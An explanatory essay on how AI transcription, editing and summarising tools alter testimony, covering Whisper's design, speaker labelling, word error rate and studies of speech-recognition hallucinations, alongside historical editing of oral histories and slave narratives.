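# How AI transcription, editing and summarising change personal and historical testimony

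## How spoken testimony becomes a written record

Testimony is a person's own account of what they saw, did, felt or suffered. Some of it is sworn, as in a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial. But most testimony is unsworn, such as when patients describe their symptoms, asylum seekers explain why they fled, or old people tell an oral historian about the street they grew up in. Oral historians call the person talking the narrator, lawyers call them the witness, and clinicians call them the patient. Here, "speaker" means any of them.

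Testimony usually begins as speech, but the judges, doctors, caseworkers and historians who use it seldom go back to what was said aloud. They read a transcript, note or summary, and in the past few years software has taken over much of the work of producing these. Every step from speech to text involves choices about wording, which can change what the speaker is on record as having said.

### From the recording to the official note

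Orozco-Espinel (2025), a historian who interviews former health workers in rural Colombia, estimates in *Doing Oral History Is Slow Work. Can Artificial Intelligence Help? (Part 2)* that a two-hour oral history interview fills about forty single-spaced pages. In an invented example of such an interview, a woman says, "We, um, we left in March, I think. No, after Easter, because my brother had already gone."

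The recording holds those words, her pauses and her tone of voice. The first written version is the raw transcript. A typist used to make it, and in many places still does, but the University of York notes that human transcription of police interviews is slow and expensive. Speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text, now produces a draft in minutes. A transcript that keeps every word, including the "um" and the repeated "we", is called a full verbatim transcript.

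The next step is cleanup, which means editing the transcript so that it reads well. Clean verbatim drops the fillers and false starts and keeps everything else: "We left in March, I think. No, after Easter, because my brother had already gone." An editor who makes heavier changes might also remove the self-correction: "We left after Easter, because my brother had already gone." The woman mentioned her brother to explain how she could date the departure, but the edited sentence makes his absence the reason the family left.

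At Columbia University, whose oral history office dates from 1948, several people worked on each transcript. According to the office's *Practices of the Oral History Research Office*, the transcriber decided which "ers" and "ums" to keep and imposed written syntax on the talk, staff edited the result, and the speaker then corrected it, a step Columbia called "audit-editing". Columbia University Libraries' *Exhibition* (2023) adds that the files often show secretaries and executive assistants doing this step on the speaker's behalf. Today an archivist or a clerk can paste the raw transcript into a language model and ask for a readable version.

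Then someone writes a summary. At Columbia, staff wrote one as the last step in processing an interview, and built the catalogue from the summaries. A summary of our invented speaker's interview might read "The family left after Easter to follow her brother," which she never said. Products such as Otter now generate a summary along with the transcript, though Orozco-Espinel finds that a person still has to edit the transcript before it is good.

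The last stage is writing the catalogue entry that lets strangers find the interview. Orozco-Espinel describes how Chris Pandza recorded details from 100 Ellis Island interviews by hand (birthdays, countries of origin, ages at immigration). He then trained GPT-3 on those examples and used it to extract the same details from all 2,000 transcripts, which saved him more than 150 hours.

In a clinic or a social services office, the written record is an official note, and a single tool may do all the work of producing it. An AI scribe listens to a consultation or meeting and drafts the note. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English local authorities are piloting tools that record, transcribe and summarise care assessments into standard templates. The UK Ministry of Justice says early results from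 its own pilot with probation officers show a 75% cut in note-taking time. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites an estimate that around a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe. In *Transcribing trust* (2025), Parker also objects to the word "transcription" for products that go on to summarise, write reports and support decisions. This is a good objection, because someone who agrees to have a meeting transcribed may not realise that the record that is kept is a summary.

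### How speech recognition turns sound into words

OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in 2022, and it remains in use. Ontario's university libraries were testing it on their own recordings in February 2026, according to OCUL's *AI & Machine Learning Project FAQ* (2026). Whisper is convenient to examine because *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its design in detail.

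Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time. It first computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder converts the chart into lists of numbers that represent the speech. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the decoder's step in one line:

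$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $h$ is the encoded speech, and $c$ is a short string of instructions, such as which language to expect. The result $p_i$ assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats.

So each word depends on both the sound and the words before it. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and they trained it on earlier parts of the transcript as well as the audio so that it could use context to resolve ambiguous sounds. On a good recording this helps, for instance in choosing between "their" and "there". But if a lorry goes past or the speaker drops her voice, $h$ carries little information about the word, and the formula approaches $P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$, the probability of a word given only the text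 before it. The model still outputs a token, and the sentence reads as fluently as those around it.

A typist who can't make out a name can leave a gap, and Columbia's older transcripts have many. Whisper has a special marker for a segment that contains no speech, but Radford and colleagues describe none for unintelligible speech. Developers can supply one. *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model whose training data include tags for unintelligible speech, noise and silence, partly to stop it inventing text in those stretches.

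The training data also push Whisper towards plausible text. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. Radford and colleagues removed low-quality sources and the machine-generated transcripts they could detect, but, as *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) points out, the remaining transcripts were not guaranteed to be perfectly accurate. Many of them named the speaker, so early versions of Whisper added plausible names that were almost always wrong, because 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is speaking. Text that nothing in the source supports is called a hallucination. Radford and colleagues fixed this problem by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

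More often, the error sounds like what was said and consists of real English words, so a spelling checker would miss it. The University of Surrey gives two examples from British courts, where off-the-shelf tools turned "my lady", which barristers pronounce "mee-lady", into "melody", and the legal term "inherent vice" into "in your advice".

Other designs share this feature. The University of Melbourne's *About Automatic Speech Recognition* describes one such design, the transducer. One network processes the sound, another predicts the next symbol from the previous ones, and a third combines their outputs.

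### Who said it

An interview transcript also has to show who is talking. If a lawyer says "so you saw the knife" and someone answers "no", the reader needs to know who answered. Engineers call this labelling of speakers diarization, and a separate program usually does it.

Peng and colleagues prepared training data with a program that separates speakers, and its steps are typical. Software finds the stretches that contain speech. It computes a set of numbers describing the voice in overlapping windows of 1.5 seconds, groups the windows with similar numbers, and treats each group as one person. Another step matches the groups to the timings of the words. The output has labels like "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", which somebody still has to connect to names. A one-word answer fills only a fraction of a window, so it could plausibly end up under the questioner's label. That could reverse the meaning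 of the testimony even if every word in the transcript is correct.

Some developers add a language model to correct the speaker labels. *DM-ASR* (2026) cites DiarizationLM, which refines the combined output of the two programs by reasoning over the text. This makes the transcript more consistent, but the labels then depend partly on who would plausibly have said the words.

Transcription is harder when people talk at once. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their model tends to transcribe the dominant voice and may miss the other. In an interview between an official and an applicant, the dominant voice may well be the official's.

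### Cleanup and summary without the sound

Once a transcript exists, most products give it to a language model with an instruction to tidy or summarise it. The model predicts a new text token by token, much as Whisper's decoder does, but from the transcript and the instruction, without access to the audio. It removes fillers by generating the whole passage again, including the parts that were supposed to stay the same, rather than by deleting words from the transcript.

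Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Ti-Audio* (2026) identifies two weaknesses: errors in the transcript carry into later steps, and cues such as emotion in the voice go largely unused. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example of the first. A test question mentioned a "mountie" at a subway. Speech recognition transcribed the word as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and the language model answered New York instead of the correct answer, Toronto.

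For the second weakness Billa offers a definition. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the thing someone wants to find out. The "acoustic surplus" is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $Y$ is the topic of a news story, the surplus is close to zero, because the words are enough. If $Y$ is whether the speaker was being sarcastic, it isn't. A witness who says bitterly "oh yes, he was very good to me" has given evidence that her transcript lacks, and no later editing of the transcript can put it back.

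Newer systems work without the hand-over. Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR writes words, speaker labels and times in a single stream from up to an hour of audio. *MOSS Transcribe Diarize Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that does the same for 90 minutes of audio, and *DiaScriber* (2026) describes a more recent one. Gemini, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Ultravox can also answer questions about audio or summarise it directly.

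Billa's tests suggest that speech models often lose tone even though they have direct access to the sound. Billa compared the speech models with cascades, pairing Whisper with the same language model that each open speech model had inside it. On sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Billa also found the literal transcript emerging in the internal calculations of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and showed that the models needed this text to do the tasks. Qwen2-Audio's answers differed from its cascade's, but on sarcasm it did little better than chance. The tests covered small models, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the much larger systems of late 2026 may make better use of the voice.

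To train the single-step system VibeVoice-ASR on long recordings, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite and merge fragmentary transcripts into coherent texts. A model that learns from tidied transcripts may well tidy speech as it transcribes, which would leave no rougher draft to compare with the result.

### Editors and lost tapes before AI

People transcribed, edited and summarised testimony long before software could. Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal programme that employed writers, collected more than 2,300 first-person accounts of slavery, by Yetman's count. Interviewers wrote up the accounts from memory and field notes, and state and national editors revised them (Tilton, 2019, *Race and Place*).

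Some revisions removed the worst of what the speakers had described. Doggett, in *Oral History of Slavery*, compared two copies of the narrative of Pet Franks, from Mississippi. The state archive's copy has two passages that the Library of Congress copy lacks. In one, a man with frozen feet knocks at the door on a winter night and dies soon afterwards. In the other, Franks meets a man on the road with his hands locked in an iron halter above his head. The man's owner had kept his hands and feet nailed to a board for two days because the man had said he would be glad if the Yankees won. Narratives from Texas were also cut. The Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* reports that the historian George Rawick compared early Texas versions with those sent to Washington and found that most of the deleted material offended white ideas of proper race relations.

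Editors also changed how people sounded. The account that Jack and Rosa Maddox gave in Texas survives in two versions, one of seventeen pages and one of seven. Not Even Past, a history site, compares their openings. Jack Maddox begins one with "Yes I was born a slave" and the other with "Yes'm, I's borned a slave". John Lomax, the project's folklore editor, tried to standardise the spelling of Black speech. The suggestions to interviewers reproduced in AccessGenealogy's *Slave Narratives* include not writing "wuz" for "was". Interviewers still wrote it, and Tilton found that "wuz" was the most common dialect word in the collection. White interviewers used 11 to 12.5 dialect words per thousand, while Black interviewers used 2.5 to 5. People usually worry that software will do the opposite and replace dialect with standard written language, which is called normalisation.

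Interviews were also checked unevenly. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016), drawing on the historian Catherine Stewart, reports that Virginia's state director refused to believe Henrietta King's account of the childhood punishment that crushed her jaw. The director visited King and heard the same story, almost word for word. She later had an all-white staff fact-check everything the state's Black interviewers produced.

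Historians can trace these changes because earlier versions survived. Columbia's oral history office, however, sometimes recorded over its tapes to save money. Its founder, Allan Nevins, modelled oral histories on published memoirs, and the office treated the bound transcript as the finished work. It argued that a speaker who could reread and correct her account would leave a more reliable one, and every scholar would quote from the same page. But without the tape, nobody can tell whether a change was the speaker's correction or the typist's mistake.

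Columbia has kept all its tapes since 1961, at the urging of its then assistant director, Elizabeth Mason. Over seven hours of unedited audio survive from the journalist Fern Marja Eckman's interview with James Baldwin, and anyone can compare them with the edited transcript and the book that followed. Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labour secretary, talked for hundreds of hours. Her transcript runs to more than 5,000 pages, but the office saved only 120 minutes of the audio.

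## What it means for a record to be faithful

The edited transcript of James Baldwin's tapes differs from the recordings. Whether the differences make it unfaithful depends on what it was supposed to preserve, and people who work with testimony aim to preserve at least four different things.

A record can be faithful to the sound of an interview, including the pauses, the tone of voice and the laugh halfway through a sentence. It can also be faithful to the words, keeping all of them in order. Many editors care more about the meaning, and will change the wording if that helps a reader understand what the speaker meant. A record can also be faithful to the account that the speaker approves. This may include things she never said in the interview, because she has since read the transcript, remembered more and corrected it.

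An editor often can't serve all four at once.

### One answer in four versions

In this invented example, an oral historian asks a retired cotton worker from Lancashire, in the north of England, about her first years at the mill. Her answer contains a false start, some dialect, a hedge and a self-correction.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full verbatim | "The foreman, he told us to— Well, um, nobody told us nowt about the dust, not as I remember. I, I started coughing, uh, two year in. No, I tell a lie, it were three." |
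| Clean verbatim | "Nobody told us nowt about the dust, not as I remember. I started coughing two year in. No, I tell a lie, it were three." |
| Edited prose | "Nobody told us anything about the dust, as far as I remember. I started coughing three years in." |
| One-line summary | The mill never warned her about the dust, which gave her a cough after three years. |

"Nowt" is northern English for "nothing", and "I tell a lie" is a common British way of saying "I've got that wrong".

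The full verbatim version has every word but leaves out the sound, so a reader can't tell whether she stopped for five seconds after "told us to" or rushed straight on. The punctuation is also partly guesswork. Portelli (1981) points out in *The Peculiarities of Oral History* that punctuation marks pauses according to the rules of grammar, but people rarely pause that way. The typist who put a dash and a capital W in the middle of this answer decided that the woman had abandoned one sentence and started another.

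The clean verbatim version leaves out the foreman. He may have told the workers to cover their mouths, or only to sweep the floor, and a lawyer suing the mill would have asked which. It also opens with a flat denial, though the woman reached that denial only on her second attempt.

In the edited prose she no longer sounds like someone from Lancashire, and the reader can't see that she first said two years. That slip matters if a doctor's letter dates the cough to her second year at the mill.

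The summary also adds a causal link between the dust and the cough. She mentioned one and then the other, but never said that the dust caused the cough. The summary leaves out her "not as I remember" too, so a statement about her memory becomes a statement about the mill. This is a small example of hardening, which means recording a guess, plan, option or report as an established fact or a completed act.

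### Who needs which version

Judges and lawyers need a speaker's exact words because a case can depend on one of them, and the rules for certifying court transcripts exist to protect that wording. A lawyer may consider the woman's abandoned sentence about the foreman the most important thing she said.

A faithful record of testimony has to keep the speaker's manner and mistakes as well as the words. The oral historian Anisa Puri told OUPblog that a quickening pace or a softened tone carries meaning that a transcript or summary often loses. Portelli describes how workers in the Italian industrial town of Terni talked about their strikes after the Second World War. Police had killed a worker there at a peace demonstration in 1949, but more than half of the speakers placed the death in 1953, during the street fighting that followed mass layoffs at the steelworks. Portelli treats the wrong date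 as evidence that these people understood the period as a single long struggle, with a dead comrade as its symbol. If an editor or language model had corrected 1953 to 1949 in the transcripts, that evidence would have been lost.

A good medical note can leave out most of what the patient said, because a clinician wants only the relevant facts. Here those are a cough and three years in a dusty job. The foreman has no bearing on the diagnosis.

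Utah State History warns that some speakers balk at an exact transcript if it seems unflattering, and suggests asking them what they would prefer. The mill worker might feel that "it were three" makes her look uneducated, or she might equally be furious that somebody had corrected it.

A record made for one reader can mislead another. Suppose the woman's doctor writes "cough, onset three years after starting mill work", and ten years later she claims compensation. The mill's lawyers can argue that she said nothing to her doctor about warnings or the lack of them. She may have said plenty. Leaving that out of the note did no harm in the clinic, but it hurts her claim.

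### How oral historians edit

The Oral History Association, the main American professional body for oral historians, doesn't prescribe a style of transcript in its general guidance. Its *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) lists transcripts, indexes and content descriptions among the things archives should provide when possible to make recordings easier to use. It also recommends that archives preserve the recording itself to established standards, and that people who use an interview avoid "manipulations of the narrator's words".

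The Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018) gives the speaker a good deal of control over her interview. Whenever possible, interviewers should let her review and approve the recording or transcript before they use it or make it public. She may be able to delete passages, correct mistakes, add clarifications, close the interview until a set date or refuse to release it at all. Anyone who later edits or excerpts it should remain true to her words and her meanings, which is hard when the two conflict.

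The Minnesota Historical Society's *Editing an Oral History Transcript* reports that researchers overwhelmingly prefer reading transcripts to listening to recordings. Much of what they take from an interview therefore depends on the rules followed by whoever made the transcript, even though a doubtful reader can in principle go back to the recording.

The Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (2022) ranks the speaker's intended meaning above fidelity to the recording. When a speaker corrects herself mid-sentence, the typist may keep only the correction: "That was before the—after the mass" becomes "That was after the mass." If she abandons a thought and never returns to it, the typist keeps it. Typists leave out "um" and "uh", and most uses of "I guess", "kind of" and "sort of", as habits of speech that clutter the page. They keep words that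 show uncertainty about a half-remembered number, as in "nineteen fifty—I want to say seven".

These rules depend heavily on the editor's judgement. Someone who has listened to the tape can usually tell when "I guess" is a habit and when it expresses doubt. A language model applying the same rule to the text alone might turn "I guess he pushed her" into "He pushed her."

Columbia's editors put significant departures from the recording in brackets. If a speaker gives a wrong date, the editors leave it and add the right one beside it, because a false statement may still be good evidence of something else. This practice would have preserved the Terni workers' wrong date of 1953. However, the editors don't mark changes made by the speaker, and the final copy shows no trace of the editing. Columbia asks readers to quote this transcript rather than the recording, mainly because the speaker has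 approved it.

Sound archivists disagree with Columbia's preference for the transcript. IASA's *Transcribing*, guidance from their international association, describes the transcript as a hybrid, neither a genuine oral record nor truly a written document, and rejects claims that it is the primary document. Both positions are reasonable, since Columbia wants to protect the account that the speaker approves and the archivists want to protect everything that only the sound can carry. But Columbia's reason no longer applies if software produces the transcript and the speaker never reads it.

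The Margaret Walker Center at Jackson State University, a historically Black university in Mississippi, adapted much of Columbia's guide but reversed its priorities. Its *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (Funderburk, 2022) makes portraying how the speaker talks and thinks the transcriber's first duty. Clarifying her meaning comes second, and editors should do that with her help if they can. The Center uses clean verbatim, but typists keep a false start if it adds any meaning, and they nearly always keep an unfinished "I think that…". They also write "kinda" and "comin'" where Columbia's typists would write "kind of" and "coming".

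Spelling can change the meaning of testimony. Columbia's typists turn "gotta" into "got to", but Funderburk warns that in African American English "got to" may mean "had the chance to". If a typist writes "we gotta vote" as "we got to vote", the reader has to guess whether the speaker was describing an obligation or a victory.

The Center also archives the speaker's hand-corrected copy with the final transcript, so a later reader can see what she changed. Utah State History suggests that anyone who cleans up a transcript say so at the top.

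### What word error rate measures

Engineers who build speech recognition usually judge it by comparing its output with a reference transcript that a person has made or corrected. The standard score is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the software got wrong, $D$ the number it missed, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the reference. A lower score is better.

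Suppose a witness gives a 100-word answer that includes "I did not sign it". One program transcribes it perfectly except that it drops "not", so its error rate is 1%. Another gets every meaningful word right but leaves out twelve "ums" and "uhs", so its error rate is 12%. The first program has the lower error rate, even though its transcript turns the witness's denial into an admission.

The score also depends on which version counts as correct. The mill worker's answer has 35 words in full verbatim. The clean version leaves out ten of them and changes none, so its error rate against the full version is 29%. If the clean version is the reference, the full one has ten extra words against 25, an error rate of 40%. A program that got every word of the full version right except for writing "somebody" instead of "nobody" would have an error rate under 3%.

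*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) finds the same effect in real recordings. It compares two reference transcripts of the same audio, one verbatim and one with the stumbles removed. Both contain the same content words, but they differ by 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. Most testimony is closer to the improvised speech of a meeting than to a rehearsed talk. On recordings like the AMI meetings, software could have an error rate of 12% and still get every content word right.

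Human transcribers differ by even more. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares four human and two machine transcripts of ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Any two of the human transcripts differed by 10% to 20%, though all four were of professional standard. Of the causes the researchers tested, the biggest was whether the transcriber had kept fillers, repetitions and false starts, followed by how they had handled the dialect's grammar. A program's error rate could rise or fall by 5% depending on whose transcript served as the reference.

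One of the programs came from Rev, an American transcription company, and its output most resembled the work of Rev's own transcribers. Rev had trained the software on transcripts by the same group, who all followed one style guide. So a good score may partly reflect a similar style in the software's output and the reference transcript.

Five of the same researchers, all from Rev, also worked on *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024), which scored speech recognition systems against several reference transcripts in deliberately opposed styles. The study concluded that published error rates probably overstate the number of content errors by a significant margin. Rev sells transcription and has an interest in that conclusion, but the gap between the two AMI references supports it.

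There are partial fixes. Digital Omnium's *A New Tool to Measure Machine-Generated Transcript Accuracy* describes a free program by an oral historian that removes speaker labels and common fillers before it counts differences. It still flags a difference when the software writes "gonna" and the archive's house style is "going to". *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* splits the error rate into content loss, which is the share of words in the cleaned reference that are missing from the output, and style, which is the remainder. By this measure, the 100-word transcript that lost "not" has a 1% content loss, while the one that lost its fillers has a 12% style difference.

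It's a real improvement, but it still gives "not" no more weight than "the". It also fails to detect invented sentences, which matters a lot for testimony. If software adds a sentence the speaker never said, none of the speaker's own words go missing, so the content loss rate doesn't change and the calculation counts the invention as a change in style.

Word error rate is still a sensible way to compare two programs on the same recordings with the same reference transcript. It is much less informative about a particular transcript. At a rate of 5%, a 5,000-word interview contains 250 errors, and the rate counts an error in "um" the same as an error in "not".

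### If every transcript is an interpretation

People who defend AI transcription can borrow an argument from scholars who were writing about human typists. It goes like this:

1. Speech contains more than writing can hold, so whoever writes it down must choose what to keep.
2. No neutral rule settles those choices. They depend on what the transcript is for and on what the transcriber believes.
3. So every transcript is an interpretation.
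4. Software that transcribes, tidies and summarises makes the same kinds of choices.
5. So AI adds nothing new, and anyone who accepts human transcripts should accept AI ones on the same terms.

Portelli supports the first premise, arguing that turning sound into text "inevitably implies reduction and manipulation" and that a truly faithful transcript, like a good translation, may need some invention. The usual authority for the second premise is Elinor Ochs, a linguist who worked on children's speech and argued in 1979 that what researchers write down reflects their theories. Hammersley (2010), in *Reproducing or constructing?*, lists nine sorts of decision that transcribers face, including what to call the speakers. If they are labelled "Teacher" and "Student", for instance, readers will assume that everybody spoke in that role throughout.

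Bucholtz (2000) wrote in *The politics of transcription* that "all transcripts take sides". Her main example is a 1995 burglary case in California, in which she helped the public defender without pay. The suspect's fiancée was also in custody, and on the police videotape he offered to confess in return for a kiss from her. In the police transcript the officer says, "I'm not going to make you deal with anybody", which sounds protective. Bucholtz heard "I'm not going to make a deal with anybody", followed by a condition, which sounds like bargaining. When the suspect asked the officer to promise him the kiss, Bucholtz heard the officer answer "Not before we talk", which the police transcript marks only as "unintelligible". The defence argued that the officer had coerced the confession, and gave the court a revised transcript. The prosecution won, and the man went to prison for life under California's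 three-strikes law.

The typist in this case was a human working for a transcription service, and Bucholtz doubts that the distortion was deliberate. She does not call her own version neutral either. The only other person who checked it was the public defender, who badly wanted her to be right.

Hammersley accepts that transcribers make decisions all the time, but not that they therefore create what they write down. The words are on the recording before anyone transcribes them, and a transcriber can mishear them only because there was something to hear. If transcribing strictly means writing down the words, he thinks there is only one correct transcript of a stretch of talk.

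If he is right, "interpretation" in the third premise covers both choices on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to keep an "um", and questions of fact, such as whether the officer said "make a deal". Bucholtz treats the officer's words as a question of fact when she argues that the police version makes nonsense of the conversation. She could reply that on a bad recording, listeners with different loyalties will hear different things and perhaps nobody can settle it. That's true, but it is a reason to mark the passage as doubtful, and it doesn't make all the hearings equally good. Every transcript involves choices, but that doesn't excuse getting the words wrong, whether a typist or a program made the transcript.

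The remaining premise is that software makes the same kinds of choices. Critics can object that its changes are unmarked and systematic, that they affect far more records, and that no editor is accountable for them. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

The complaint about unmarked changes is the weakest, because people make them too. At Columbia, typists drop fillers and speakers rewrite whole passages, all without marking the changes. Italian courts, as Portelli described them in 1981, changed testimony more than any cleanup tool does. The judge listened to the witness and dictated a version in legal language to the clerk, and that version became the record. An AI scribe that turns a patient's story into clinical prose does much the same thing. Software can even make changes easier to trace, because anyone who keeps the raw transcript can automatically compare it with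 the cleaned one. But the raw transcript can itself be wrong, because the program has already chosen between phrases such as "make a deal" and "make you deal", and the choice can only be checked against the recording.

Human transcribers can also alter speech systematically. Funderburk cites an analysis of life histories that the Federal Writers' Project collected in the American South around 1939. The transcribers, mostly white women, used dialect spellings for 85% of Black speakers and 45% of white ones. Bucholtz mentions research showing that court reporters corrected the grammar of judges and lawyers but not that of ordinary witnesses.

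Human transcribers do not all have the same habits, as the four transcripts that Heuser and colleagues collected show. When two typists disagree about a word, a reader who has both versions knows to go back to the tape. Agreement between two archives' transcripts proves very little if both archives ran the same program on the same recording. A popular speech model can also spread a mistake much further than one office's style guide, putting it into the records of clinics, courts and archives in the same week. But a consistent mistake is easier to find. Once somebody notices that a program writes "melody" for "my lady", she can search every transcript for it.

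A more serious problem is that no one can answer for the changes. Bucholtz also studied a newspaper's transcript of a radio discussion about the 1992 unrest in Los Angeles. The newspaper had cut 67 lines from one Black panellist's argument, which made him seem less logical than he was. It had also added verbs that he didn't use, while keeping his "ain't". She contacted the copy editor, who explained that the staff try to turn "broken English" into "the best English possible". The answer was poor, but it revealed a policy that Bucholtz could criticise. An archivist who asks a language model why it changed a sentence will get a fluent reply, but can't tell whether it describes what happened.

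People who transcribe interviews also ask others about phrases that seem odd. *Oral History Week 3*, a 2025 blog post, retells a story from the University of Kentucky, where a student transcribing an interview with the novelist Robert Penn Warren heard him call somebody a "rack of turd". The student found this odd and asked a librarian, who worked out that Warren had said "raconteur". An institution that uses AI can put a named person in charge of such questions, but that person may not notice the odd phrases.

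But the premise fails most clearly at Hammersley's distinction between a transcriber and a novelist. A typist who can't make out a word may guess badly, but she bases her guess on a sound. Speech recognition can still predict likely words from the text so far when there is little or no speech in the audio. It is then making up dialogue, as a novelist does, and the invented words appear in the transcript under the speaker's name.

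## Words that nobody said

Readers can often correct an ordinary transcription error because a mishearing keeps some of the original sound. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) mentions a transcript that has "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", and most readers would guess what the speaker said. An invented sentence, or hallucination, gives them no such clue. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid people to label transcription errors and counted text as hallucinated only if it had no phonetic correspondence with the recording.

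van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic*, recorded ten Dutch people aged 65 or over talking to a health chatbot. One speech recognition model turned "goedemiddag" ("good afternoon") into Dutch words meaning "green the medallion". Nobody would take that for something the person said. But when somebody said "weer te ingewikkeld" ("too complicated again"), a version of Whisper wrote a sentence meaning "yes, it is very good". The participants were playing the part of a patient, so this wasn't a real complaint. If it had been, a nurse reading the transcript would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

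These sentences are hard for software to detect, too. The *HALAS* study used a language model to score how improbable each transcript was, but the scores identified hallucinations only slightly better than guessing.

### What the 2023 tests found

Koenecke and colleagues took nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows a brain injury, often a stroke, and makes it hard to speak. The 437 speakers, some with aphasia and some without, talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper.

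Whisper's inventions often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for them by sending it the same audio in April and May 2023. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper followed this with an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May with one about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the human transcriber. The researchers then checked the flagged segments by hand.

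Researchers confirmed that Whisper had hallucinated in 187 audio segments, or 1.4% of those tested. One speaker, telling a story about a cat in a tree, said that a girl had called her father to bring it down. Whisper transcribed this correctly but added, "The others sat next to her and fondled her." Another speaker recalled insisting that nothing was wrong while their wife made a doctor's appointment. Whisper added, "And I said, you know, you got quite a handicap."

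The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. Another 8% had what they call false authority, which includes "Thank you for watching!" That phrase matters less for testimony because most readers will recognise it as a stray video caption. An invented relative or illness is much more dangerous because it resembles what people say in interviews.

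The 1.4% figure is probably too low. If Whisper invented the same sentence in both April and May, the two transcripts matched and the program didn't flag them. The researchers also left out transcripts that switched into another language, although at least one of these was a hallucination.

Even a low rate of invention per segment adds up over an interview. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a 2024 blog post, calculates that if 1% of segments contain an invention, an interview of 100 segments has a 37% chance of containing none ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). This assumes that the errors are independent. A commenter on the post suspected that they cluster, with most interviews nearly clean and a noisy minority full of inventions. The post also quotes an Associated Press report about a University of Michigan researcher who found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings.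 If errors are independent, a 1% rate would produce that result in meetings of about 160 segments.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev. They found no comparable hallucinations and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, and the other services might have failed on different ones.

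The researchers retested Whisper in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI had updated it, and only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because 125 of the 187 had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs. In a fresh random sample of 250 segments, the researchers found one new hallucination.

### Why software writes over silence

When there is little sound, Whisper's decoder relies on the preceding words, and it can leave a silence blank only by ending the transcript immediately. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) argues that the decoder is worst at stopping because it was trained to write fluent text.

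In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal noises, background sounds and pure silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these inventions were "thank you", and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited the subtitlers. The researchers attribute this to Whisper's training on video transcriptions. Captions often thank the viewer over closing music, so the model presumably learned to associate wordless sound with such phrases.

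When the researchers cut the same noise to different lengths, Whisper usually produced different text, so the particular sound seems to matter less than one might expect.

A speech recognition model that stops following the audio doesn't necessarily invent fluent text. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, disrupted the internal processing of two other models so that the audio no longer guided them properly. The output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 examples they judged was a fluent fabrication. This fits the idea that the decoder must also be good at writing plausible text. If so, better language models could make inventions harder to spot, unless developers also tie the output more closely to the audio. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) studies transcription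 systems built around language models and traces their hallucinations mainly to internal weights that favour text over audio.

### Filters and retraining

The simplest remedy is to remove the silence first. A voice activity detector finds the stretches containing speech and passes only those to the speech recognition model. Barański and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding noise before or after clips of speech. Without a detector, Whisper hallucinated on 21.3% of the recordings. A detector called SileroVAD cut this to 0.2%, though an older one only cut it to 12.5%. Whisper also has a setting that skips long silences. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) tested Whisper with this setting switched on, using an archive's recordings, and found no words added after the audio ended.

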